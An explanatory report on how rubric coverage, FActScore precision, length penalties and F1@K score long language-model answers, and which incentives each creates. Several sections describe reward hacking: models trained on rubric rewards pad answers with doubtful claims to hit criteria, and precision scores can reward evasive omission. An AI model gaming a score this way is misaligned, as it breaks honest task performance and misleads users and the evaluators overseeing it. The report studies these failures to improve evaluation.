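# Scoring long answers for precision and length as well as coverage

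## Why does counting only the hits reward longer answers?

Many questions that people ask language models have no single correct answer. A parent asks what to do about a child's fever, or a student asks how two theories differ, and the answer runs to several paragraphs that no one can check against an answer key. Graders usually use a rubric instead, a list of weighted criteria written for one question, and score the answer by the weighted share of criteria it meets. This score measures coverage, meaning how much of the wanted content the answer contains. It leaves out everything else in the answer, including errors, repetition and unrequested advice. Several newer scores try to account for this other content by also measuring precision (how much of the answer is any good) or length. The choice of score matters beyond testing because developers also train models on these scores, which pushes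 the models toward whatever raises them.

### From a checklist to a reward

Rubrics come from educational measurement, where they turn tacit judgments of quality into written criteria that different markers can apply in the same way (Chen, Han and colleagues, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, 2026). This section concerns rubrics that Chen and colleagues call atomic, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. Shan and Shao note in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) that these checklists are easy to add up but coarse.

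*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical rubric. The question describes a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The rubric has seven criteria. Applying the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for amounts of ions) earn 5 points each. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first earns 4. Showing the calculation and using the patient's weight and blood values earn 3 each, and saying what the base deficit means earns 2. The seventh criterion also concerns an omission, taking off a point if the answer doesn't mention the risk of correcting too fast.

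The grader, usually another language model, reads the question, the answer and the criteria, then marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Without the seventh criterion, the weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 22. An answer that states the formula, works through it and recommends 150 mEq gets 13 points, or 0.59. Adding a sentence on why the correction is only partial raises the score to 17 points, or 0.77. Adding three more paragraphs on the causes of acidosis would leave it at 0.77, even if half of what they said were wrong.

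Gunjal and colleagues used scores of this kind as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces attempts and an algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Their model, the small open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each training question. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and the algorithm shifted the model toward those that scored above the rest of their group. The researchers tested the results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria that physicians wrote. In the best variant, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. The model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a grader's marks without a rubric.

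### The price of one more claim

An answer can be split into claims, short statements that a grader can check one by one. A claim is supported if the chosen source of evidence (a reference work, a search result, an expert) bears it out. In information retrieval terms, precision is the share of the answer's claims that are good, and recall is the share of the wanted content that the answer contains. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plain rubric score is a recall score. Its denominator is the weight of the rubric, which stays the same however long the answer gets.

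Now suppose a model is considering one more claim. The claim earns g points if it hits and costs c points if it misses, and it hits with probability p. Adding it changes the expected score by

p × g − (1 − p) × c

which is above zero whenever p is greater than c / (g + c). Call that threshold the break-even probability: how likely a claim must be to earn credit before adding it raises the expected score. If a miss costs as much as a hit earns, the break-even probability is one half. If a miss costs a quarter as much, it is 0.2. If a miss costs nothing, it is zero, and any claim with any chance at all is worth making.

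The model normally cannot see the rubric while it answers, so it cannot pick out the few claims that will count. When only hits are counted, an extra claim can raise the score but cannot lower it, so the best strategy is to include every claim that might score. This report uses "coverage gaming" to mean adding content because it may hit a scored item, whether or not it helps the reader.

In practice, a wrong claim can lower the score a little. An answer that recommends 150 mEq in one paragraph and 780 in another may fail the criterion about a clear dose. But a wrong claim has this effect only if it contradicts a correct one, and most don't.

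Suppose a model could make 40 claims in answer to a question, in four groups of ten. Each claim in the first group has a 0.95 probability of being supported, compared with 0.70 in the second, 0.45 in the third and 0.10 in the last, which is not far from guessing. The score gives one point for every supported claim and nothing for the others. The model makes its claims in order, from most to least likely to be supported.

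| Claims made | Expected hits | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 40 | 22 | 18 |

A model that maximises this score makes all 40 claims. The last ten add one expected hit and nine expected errors, so the expected score rises from 21 to 22, even though few readers would want those claims. This example credits every supported claim, whereas a rubric credits only those its writer thought to list. With a rubric, the probabilities of a hit would be lower, but making every claim would still be the best policy, because any claim with a nonzero chance of a hit raises the expected score.

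Some hits are also harder to get than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this argument about medical rubrics. A weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed number of points, so a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care can score the same as a reminder to drink water, even though the reminder is very easy to produce and the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model does not reliably have.

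The researchers checked this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and grading them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, and recommending a needless test raised it by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the effects of the deletion and the needless test are no bigger than noise.

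### What happened when models trained on it

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examine the consequences most carefully in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising a score while moving away from what the score stands for. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics from RubricHub, a large machine-written collection. In the run most relevant here, the grader was GPT-OSS-120B. It was fairly good, agreeing on 92% of its verdicts with a reference panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

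The panel then compared answers from before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three models judged both times, so grading mistakes during training cannot be the main explanation. The trained model did meet more of the criteria, but its answers were worse.

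The judges without a rubric also scored separate qualities from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the reason in the rubrics, using a model to sort 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which concern errors and other things to leave out, carried 8.6%. This imbalance is unsurprising because rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain but not all the ways it might ramble or mislead. As a model was trained, the share of presence-based criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

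Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), but there was no such link for absence-based criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational. Length and the number of criteria met both rose during training, so they would correlate whether or not one caused the other. The team also ran each configuration only once.

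In their data, meeting more presence-based criteria went together with making more claims and more incorrect claims, but was hardly related to the share of claims that were incorrect. This fits the lottery-ticket picture, since the model seems to have made more errors because it made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be wrong. The judges scored factual correctness by the number of errors, with the lowest mark for five or more, so a longer answer with the same error rate does worse on that scale.

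A weaker grader makes answers grow more. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the grader, medical answers became 4.1 times as long, compared with 2.8 times with the stronger grader. Science answers became 2.4 times as long with the weaker grader and 1.6 times with the stronger one. In the worked example, a lenient grader would raise the chance that a doubtful claim earns credit. Answers lengthened under both graders, though, so better grading only partly solves the problem.

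Ryu and colleagues found the same pattern with a different grader, but they used the same starting model and the same medical collection, so their result is closer to a repeat than a new case. Average answer length rose from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and recall rose from 22.6% to 35.7%. Precision, which they define as the share of sentences that are both correct and needed, fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. A judge without a rubric preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's 3.1% of the time. On science questions, length grew less, from 2,673 to 4,453 characters, and the judge preferred the trained model's answer 38.6% of the time.

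Counting only the hits can reward longer answers even without a rubric. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes training a model to name emotions in any words it chose, with a reward for matching the words on a reference list. Synonyms did not affect the metric, and each extra word was another chance to match, so the model produced long strings of emotion words. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a penalty on the number of words.

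Length is only part of the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that a Qwen3-4B model wrote answers four times as long after training on medical rubrics. Its rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Another version, trained with half the room to write, gave answers that were 42% shorter but scored only 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, apparently because a model that has learned to collect easy points keeps doing so in less space.

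Writing tasks were an exception in the same work. Judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model almost every time on these tasks. It isn't clear why writing differs. One suggestion in the paper is that models may work new material into a piece of writing, whereas in medicine they tack it on.

### A rubric that made answers shorter

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) report in *Health-SCORE* that answers became shorter with training. They condensed HealthBench's physician-written criteria into 29 general ones, had a model pick the relevant ones for each question (11.5 on average), and trained Qwen3 models on the result. Final answers averaged 364 tokens (word fragments, the units in which models read and write), compared with 683 for the original model. The average was 601 tokens after training on five fixed, generic criteria, and 425 after training on the physicians' own rubrics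 for each question.

The list of criteria partly explains this. Criterion 10 explicitly requires that the response not be long, redundant or verbose, and criterion 2 forbids inventing clinical information. But these criteria cannot be the whole explanation, because the physicians' original rubrics shortened the answers nearly as much. Those rubrics are less lopsided than RubricHub's. By Mahmoud and colleagues' count, absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, and some of them subtract points.

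Yang and colleagues' set-up also differed in that they put the criteria into the model's instructions during training, so it had less need to guess what would count. Their questions were different too, coming from the part of HealthBench that deals with health data, where extra content is often plainly a fault. In one example, the model had to turn a parent's notes on a child's ear infection into a structured medical record. The original model added examination findings that the notes never mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum, and scored −0.25. The trained model left them out and scored 0.82.

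Yang and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. They also warn that shorter answers can still contain other shortcuts, such as stock phrases and unnecessary disclaimers. Still, their result shows that answers tend to grow longer but do not always do so. Whether they grow depends on what the rubric penalizes, and probably also on the kind of task and whether the model can see the rubric.

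Researchers have tried four kinds of remedy. The first is to check every claim in the answer and score the share that is supported, sometimes in combination with recall. The second is to add criteria with negative points, so that specific faults lower the score. The third is to include a precision term in the rubric reward, which in Ryu and colleagues' version counts the sentences that are both correct and needed. The fourth and bluntest is to penalize length itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that evaluations of frontier models on HealthBench now do this.

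## What does scoring the share of supported claims reward?

If a grader checks every claim in an answer and reports the share that are supported, a model can no longer add doubtful claims without risking a lower score. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known score of this kind, FActScore. It removes the reward for guessing but overcorrects, because the answer with the best expected score is now a very short one.

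### How FActScore works

Min and colleagues asked language models to write biographies because these consist mostly of specific statements that can be checked against Wikipedia. Their method splits each biography into single claims, or "atomic facts", because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A checker then compares each fact with a chosen source, in this case English Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports.

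For example, one sentence claiming that the performer Ylona Garcia appeared in three named television shows splits into eight facts. Annotators found support for four of them, including that she appeared in a show called ASAP. They found no support for her appearing in the other two. They labelled the remaining two facts, that those other programmes are TV shows, irrelevant because these matter only if she was in the programmes. Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so the sentence scores 4/8, or 0.5.

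A model's FActScore is the average share of supported claims in the biographies it wrote, excluding any it declined to write. When human annotators checked biographies of 183 people, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so there is also an automatic version, in which one model splits the text into facts and another reads five retrieved Wikipedia passages and judges each fact true or false. For each model scored, the best automatic variant came within two percentage points of the human score.

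The absolute scores depend heavily on which models split the answers into claims and check them. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the method with freely available models and rescored the same biographies. GPT-4 scored 50%, compared with 73% and 60% under the two original automatic versions. But across ten models, the new scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the original ones, so the method is much better at ranking models than at measuring how accurate each one is.

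### Three assumptions and a warning

One of the definition's three assumptions is that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, depending on the model, and Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements to real ambiguity. For example, the title of Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer includes the word "inventor", but he commercialized the metal detector rather than inventing it.

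Another assumption is that the source doesn't contradict itself. This holds fairly well for biographies, although Wikipedia gives two different start years for one ambassador's term. The assumption is harder to defend where good sources often disagree, and Min and colleagues say the score is not suitable there.

The remaining assumption, that every fact matters equally, causes more trouble. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took model answers to 6,733 questions and had another model remove or falsify the most important piece of information in each. When the question is which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the altered answers either leave out that he was Apache or call him Sioux, but keep the rest about his life and reputation. FActScore hardly changed when the key fact was missing, and fell by only about 5–7% when it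 was wrong.

Min and colleagues warn that the score does not measure recall. A model that often declines to answer or states fewer facts may score higher, even though nobody wants that behaviour. They recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts next to the score. Both make a difference in their results. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests and InstructGPT 0.5%. If each refusal counted as zero, ChatGPT's lead would shrink from 15.8 points to 7.7.

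The number of facts matters just as much. In the larger automatic comparison, Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B, two open models of the time, had nearly the same precision, at 47.7% and 46.6%. But Alpaca's biographies averaged about 17 facts and Vicuna's about 51, so a typical Vicuna biography contained roughly three times as many supported facts and three times as many unsupported ones. Precision alone can't determine which is better, because that depends on what the reader wants.

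### When does one more claim help?

Suppose an answer contains C claims so far, of which S are supported. Adding a claim that is supported with probability p changes the expected precision from S/C to

(S + p) / (C + 1)

which is higher than S/C only if p is greater than S/C. The break-even probability is therefore the precision of the answer so far. A new claim has to beat the average of the claims already there.

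The earlier formula, c / (g + c), gives the same result, S/C, because a supported claim now raises the score by (C − S) / (C(C + 1)) and an unsupported one lowers it by S / (C(C + 1)). Unlike a fixed penalty, this penalty grows with the answer's precision. At a precision of 0.95, an unsupported claim lowers the score 19 times as much as a supported claim raises it. At 0.55, the ratio is about 1.2.

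In the running example of forty possible claims, expected precision is 0.95 after ten claims, 0.825 after twenty, 0.70 after thirty and 0.55 after all forty. A model that maximises precision stops within the first group of ten, because adding claims from the second group, where seven in ten are right, would lower its expected precision below 0.95.

The score also gives the model no reason to include every claim in the first group. One claim with a 0.95 probability of being supported has the same expected precision as ten such claims. If one claim is even slightly more likely to be supported than the others, stating only that claim gives the highest expected score. When every claim in an answer is supported, adding more can't raise the score, and adding one that might be unsupported lowers the expected score.

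Precision sets a lower bar for adding claims to a poor answer. If only 20% of an answer's claims are supported, adding one with a 45% chance of being supported raises the expected score, even though that claim is more likely wrong than right. Precision can therefore reward a bad model for guessing while discouraging a good model from including claims that are probably right.

A short answer scores well only if the model also picks its surest claims. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) tests a model trained only to prefer the shortest of several answers. That model made very few claims and still did poorly on FActScore.

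### The penalty for short answers

The paper's definition does nothing to stop one-line answers, but the code that Min (2023) released does. The changelog, which Safety CLI, a service that tracks software packages, reproduces, says a later update added a penalty for very short texts. It resembles the one in BLEU, an older score for machine translation that marks down translations shorter than the reference. The code multiplies the precision of an answer with n facts by

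exp(1 − 10/n) if n is 10 or less, and 1 if n is more than 10.

The 10 is a default that users can change or switch off. For one fact the factor is exp(−9), or about 0.0001. For five facts it is exp(−1), about 0.37, and for ten it is exp(0), which is 1. In the running example, this gives:

| Claims made | Expected precision | Penalty factor | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
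| 5 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.825 | 1 | 0.825 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |

The penalty raises the best answer's length from one claim to exactly ten, or roughly two sentences according to Min. Past ten claims, the penalty has no effect and the score is again the share of supported claims, so adding an eleventh claim with a 0.70 probability of being supported lowers the expected score to about 0.93.

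Below ten facts, the incentive reverses, and adding a false fact raises the score as long as the answer has at least one supported fact. For example, an answer with nine facts, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a length factor of 0.895, so it scores 0.895. If the model adds a tenth fact that it knows to be false, precision falls to 0.9 but the factor rises to 1, so the score rises to 0.900. The break-even probability is therefore zero below ten facts, as it is when a score counts only hits. Once the answer has ten facts, the break-even probability rises to the answer's precision.

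The code also treats an answer with no facts as a refusal and drops it from the average. A model that can state only one fact about someone would therefore score better by saying nothing, since a one-fact answer scores almost zero. The code does report the response rate separately, so a careful user could notice the refusals.

None of this matters much for the penalty's purpose, which is to guard against models that always answer in a few words. The models in the original comparison averaged between 17 and 61 facts per biography, and Min notes that the penalty would usually leave their ranking unchanged. But someone who used the penalty as a training reward would be relying on it to set how much a model says, which it wasn't designed to do.

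### Do longer answers really contain more errors?

The running example assumes that a model makes its surest claims first. Min and colleagues found that facts late in a biography were less often supported than early ones. They suggested that this happens because early facts, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training data, and because early errors may lead to later ones.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people, changing only the requested length, from about 100 to 500 words in steps of 100. They did the same for 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. Their checker compared each fact with Wikipedia first, then searched Google for any that Wikipedia did not support. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of facts, compared with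 70% for FActScore's checker.

Precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These are small declines for answers five times as long. If the number of facts grew in proportion to the number of words, the additional 400 words of biography were about 89.5% accurate. Most people who wanted to know about the person would be glad to have those extra words, but including them lowers the precision score.

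The researchers then tested three explanations on the biographies. The first was that one error leads to more. A fact was slightly more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was, with a correlation of about 0.1, but there was no clear effect beyond that. They also planted mistakes in the opening sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. The rest of the text was 91.2% accurate with the planted errors and 90.8% without them.

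Next they tested whether a long text is harder to continue accurately. The model wrote a section of varying length on the person's early life or personal life, then 200 words on their career. About 92.5% of the claims in the career section were supported, however much text came before it.

The tests best supported what Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion, in which the model runs out of things it knows well and moves on to things it knows less well. They compared 400 words on a single topic with 200 words on each of two topics, and pooled the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. Splitting the words between two topics raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points, for example from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career. The running example has the same pattern but a much steeper drop, from 0.95 to 0.10. These tests show how output changes with the request but not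 what the model knows internally, and nearly all of them used GPT-4o.

Facts exhaustion probably doesn't explain the whole effect for every model. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) asked 16 smaller models the same five factual questions separately and then all together. The questions determined which facts the models had to give, so the models could not choose the ones they were surest of. Nearly all still did worse when asked the questions together. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51% on the first question to 30% on the fifth.

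Errors also clustered in that study. After three wrong answers in a row, the next was right only 24% of the time. Some of this clustering may occur because a model knows little about a topic and gets most of it wrong. Zhao and colleagues removed that effect by measuring errors relative to each answer's average, and found very little clustering left. But the fall in accuracy from the first question to the fifth suggests that, at least for small models, covering more in one answer can itself reduce accuracy.

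### Comparing models that write different amounts

GPT-4o's precision on biographies is four points higher when a user asks for 100 words instead of 500. A gap of that size between two different models may therefore reflect how much they write more than how reliable they are. Models with similar precision can also differ in how much they know. Min and colleagues found GPT-4 and ChatGPT about equally precise, but GPT-4 stated 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT stated 37. Keeping the same precision over so many more facts suggests that GPT-4 knew more.

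The best check is to ask every model for the same length, or to compare them at several lengths. If that isn't possible, researchers can adjust for length statistically, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) did for 50 concise and 50 verbose answers based on retrieved documents. The concise answers looked better supported before the adjustment, but the verbose ones did afterward. However, the link between length and support was strong on only one of the three question sets, and when two groups differ mainly in length, the outcome depends heavily on how the adjustment models length's effect. The result therefore gives more reason to distrust the raw comparison than to prefer long answers.

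Making more claims doesn't always add much coverage. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) scored six models on both precision and coverage, using facts from retrieved web pages as the list of wanted content. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list and GPT-4o mini made about five. Gemini's coverage was similar to GPT-4o mini's (44% and 43%), but its precision was lower (29% and 39%).

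Measuring coverage as well as precision can greatly change how models rank. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) had models explain strategy decisions in Formula 1 races, where timing data make it possible to list every relevant fact, such as the laps on which a driver stopped for tyres. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 was the most precise of six leading models at 0.89, but it covered only 46% of the relevant facts and came last on the score that combined precision and coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 0.82, covered 84% of the facts and came first. The effect was much weaker in English and Spanish, where the most precise model in each language still came second on the combined score.

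### When is precision enough?

The case for precision alone is strongest where a false statement does far more harm than a missing one. A pharmacist looking up a maximum dose, or a lawyer checking whether a cited case exists, can look elsewhere if the answer is incomplete, but may act on a wrong one. Suppose a false claim does nine times as much harm as a true claim does good. The break-even probability is then 0.9, so the right answer in the running example contains only the first ten claims, and scoring by precision also rules out the other thirty.

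Precision is also more practical to score because it requires only the answer and a source to check it against, while recall requires a list of what the answer should have contained. No such list exists for most open questions; Formula 1 is unusual in having a complete record. Jafari and colleagues point out that the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the person wants.

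Even where errors do serious harm, though, precision is not quite the right score, because it gives the model no reason to make more than one good claim. Deducting nine points per false claim gives it a reason to make all ten good claims, since each adds to the expected total. The short-answer penalty also produces ten claims in the example, but only because its threshold of ten matches the number of good claims. If there were only six good claims, it would encourage the model to add four worse ones.

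The more basic objection is that precision doesn't distinguish careful answers from evasive ones, since both can score 1.0. A careful answer leaves out what the model doesn't know, while an evasive one leaves out things the model does know but might get wrong, or that someone might dispute. Models can learn this evasion in training. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. The Geronimo answer has the same problem, since it omits his tribe, the only thing asked about.

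Asking for more may not reveal which kind of answer it is. When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact the data supported, their average coverage fell from 60% to 47%. So the models were not leaving facts out only because nobody had asked for detail. Without the short-answer penalty, an answer to a parent asking about a child's fever could get full marks for precision by saying only that fevers are common and usually come from infections, even though it leaves out when to call a doctor.

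## How does a target number of claims change what is worth adding?

Setting a target number of supported claims, K, and marking an answer down for falling short of it can keep very short answers from scoring well. The resulting score, F1@K, combines precision with progress toward the target. This encourages longer answers, but a model can now raise its expected score by adding claims that are more likely to be false than true.

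### How F1@K works

Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced F1@K in 2024 along with SAFE, an automatic evaluator that splits an answer into claims and checks each one with Google searches. They wanted to measure recall without a list of everything an ideal answer would contain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that K is the number of supported claims up to which a user cares about recall. Adding claims beyond K does not raise the recall score.

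Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, and Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, both adopted the score. For an answer with C claims, of which S are supported,

precision = S / C

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and an answer with no supported claims scores zero. The last formula is the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of its two numbers. With a target of 20, an answer consisting of one true claim has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05. The ordinary average of those would be 0.53, but the harmonic mean is 0.10. Huang and Chen preferred F1@K to precision alone for this reason.

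### Half the current score

As long as S is below the target, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (C + K)

Adding a claim that is supported with probability p changes the expected score from F = 2S / (C + K) to 2(S + p) / (C + K + 1). This is an improvement if p is greater than F/2, half the current score.

F cannot exceed 1, so the break-even probability cannot exceed one half, and it is usually well below that. If an answer currently scores 0.6, a claim with a 35% chance of being supported is worth adding, even though it is probably unsupported.

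The threshold for precision alone was S/C. Here it is S / (C + K), as if the answer contained K additional unsupported claims. One more error makes little difference among so many, so the model can include claims it is less sure of.

Once S reaches K, recall stays at 1 and the threshold is S/C again. For an answer with 28 claims, 20 of them supported, the threshold jumps from 0.42 just below a target of 20 to 0.71 once the answer reaches it.

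### The running example

The table shows the score for the forty possible claims under three targets. The model again makes its surest claims first.

| Claims made | K = 20 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.633 | 0.173 | 0.0905 |
| 20 | 0.825 | 0.275 | 0.1500 |
| 30 | 0.824 | 0.323 | 0.1826 |
| 40 | 0.710 | 0.314 | 0.1833 |

With K = 20, the answer with twenty claims scores 0.825, so the break-even probability is about 0.41. Claims in the third group each have a 0.45 chance of being supported, so adding them raises the score until it peaks near 0.836, after seven or eight additions, at 27 or 28 claims. By then about 20 claims are supported, the break-even probability jumps above 0.7, and nothing else is worth adding.

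With K = 200, the model should make all forty claims. After thirty, the score is 0.183 and the break-even probability is 0.091, just below the 0.10 probability that a claim in the last group is correct. A target this far out of reach therefore leads to the same forty-claim answer as counting hits alone. In this example, any target from 21 to 179 leads to exactly thirty claims, because the probability of being correct drops so steeply after the thirtieth claim, from 0.45 to 0.10.

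These figures are approximate because they put the expected number of supported claims into the formula. For K = 100 and K = 200 the result is exact, because forty claims can't reach the target and the score is then proportional to S. Close to the target, the approximation slightly overestimates the score, because an answer that overshoots the target by having more supported claims than expected gains less than an answer with fewer loses. If we instead average the score over every possible number of supported claims, assuming that the claims are independent, the peak for K = 20 moves to 23 claims, with an expected score of 0.828. At that peak, the model still adds claims that are more likely wrong than right, but only three.

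### The same rule for classifiers

The problem of guessing to maximise F1 is much older than language models. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) studied programs that decide whether a label applies to each item in a batch. They proved that if the program's probabilities are accurate, it should apply the label whenever the probability is at least F/2, where F is the best F1 score it can achieve. Their formula uses the number of items in the data that truly deserve the label instead of K, which an evaluator chooses.

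*Optimizing F-Measures* (2012) supports two shortcuts in the running example. Ye, Chai and colleagues cite Lewis's 1995 result that the best selection always consists of the most probable items, so the model can work down its list. They also prove that for large test sets the expected score is close to the score calculated from expected proportions.

Under the F/2 rule, whether to label an item depends on the other items in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the batch, the program should apply the label. But if the batch is large and every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the program should not apply the label. For long answers, this means that a doubtful claim can be worth adding to a weak answer but not to a strong one, which gives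 models that know less more reason to guess.

In the extreme case, a program has no information and gives every item the same probability. Lipton and colleagues prove that it should then apply the label to everything, however rare the label is. They consider the example of tagging medical articles with a vocabulary of 26,853 subject terms. A program that has lost the evidence it needs to recognise a rare term would maximise the average F1 across terms by applying that term often, which they call "far from desirable".

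F1@K gives language models the same incentive. Suppose each claim a model makes about a subject has a one in ten chance of being supported, and the model can't distinguish the better claims from the worse ones. With a target of 20, its expected score after C claims is about 0.2C / (C + 20), which keeps rising until it has made 200 claims, 180 of them unsupported. That answer would score 0.18, compared with 0.10 for a twenty-claim answer and zero for an answer that only admitted ignorance.

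### Changing the weight on precision

The "half" in the rule comes from giving precision and recall equal weight. A more general score, F-beta, has a setting β that controls how much recall counts. Below the target it is

F-beta = (1 + β²) × S / (C + β² × K)

and the same algebra as before gives a break-even probability of F / (1 + β²), where F now stands for the F-beta score.

Ye and colleagues note that the score equals precision at β = 0 and approaches recall as β approaches infinity. The break-even threshold for adding a claim is the answer's precision at β = 0, half the score at β = 1, and a fifth of the score at β = 2. For very large β, it approaches zero, which is the threshold when only hits count.

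β discourages guessing more directly than K does. With K = 20 and β = 0.5, the running example still scores 0.825 after twenty claims, but the threshold is now 0.66, so the model stops at twenty and leaves out every claim that is more likely wrong than right. Ye and colleagues say that most people use β = 1, as do the studies of long answers discussed here, so K is usually the main control on guessing.

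### Who chooses the target?

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per response that their evaluator, VeriScore, extracts across all the models being compared. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked. They used 16 models and calculated K separately for each kind of task. K was 32 for LongFact, a collection of prompts that call for detailed factual answers, 26 for biographies, and 11 for conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

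Setting K to the median number of claims per response is easy and adapts to the task, but the median measures how much models write rather than how much readers want. About half the responses contain fewer than K claims, so they can't get full recall even if they contain no errors. Adding models that make more claims to the comparison raises the target for the other models, even though their answers haven't changed.

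Changing K can reverse a ranking. In the running example, a careful answer that makes the first ten claims scores higher than a longer one that makes thirty if K is 13 or less, but lower if K is 14 or more. As K rises to 20, the longer answer's score stays at 0.824 while the careful answer's keeps falling. If a developer trained models on this score and then recalculated the median, the target would probably go up.

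Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. In their LongFact results, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest precision of all 16 models, at 90.8%, but it wrote only about ten sentences per answer and scored 64.7. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a very small open model, wrote 22 sentences per answer and scored 70.3, even though more than a third of its claims were unsupported.

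This may be fair for prompts that call for detail. It is harder to defend on FreshQA, where K was 4 and most questions need only a short answer. The same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 1.5 sentences with 65.7% of its claims supported, and the small Qwen model averaged 7.1 sentences with 35.9% supported, yet they scored 44.0 and 43.9. Most people who asked a short question would surely not consider those two models equally good.

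Song and colleagues themselves say it is debatable whether longer responses should always win. Length also doesn't fully explain the scores in their data. On FreshQA, Claude 3 Haiku beat GPT-4o by 77.9 to 58.2 with answers about twice as long, but a larger share of its claims was also supported (75.3% against 67.9%).

### A target of one hundred

Huang and Chen set K at 100, far above any of Song and colleagues' medians. They tested models on the part of LongFact that asks about specific objects, such as people, places and events. Following SAFE's procedure, they also asked in every prompt for as many details and examples as possible. A high target makes sense here because the user has asked for everything, but the score then partly measures how fully a model follows that request. GPT-3.5 Turbo made 52 claims per answer with 89.3% precision and scored 61.6, while OLMo-7B-Instruct made 132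 with 66.8% precision and scored 75.4.

The same target also determined which answers counted as good examples when Huang and Chen trained models. An answer qualified if its F1@100 was above 0.75. An error-free answer needs more than 60 claims to score that high, so one with 50 would have counted as a bad example. Teaching a model to write at length when asked is fine, but the model may also learn to do so when a user just wants to know what year something happened.

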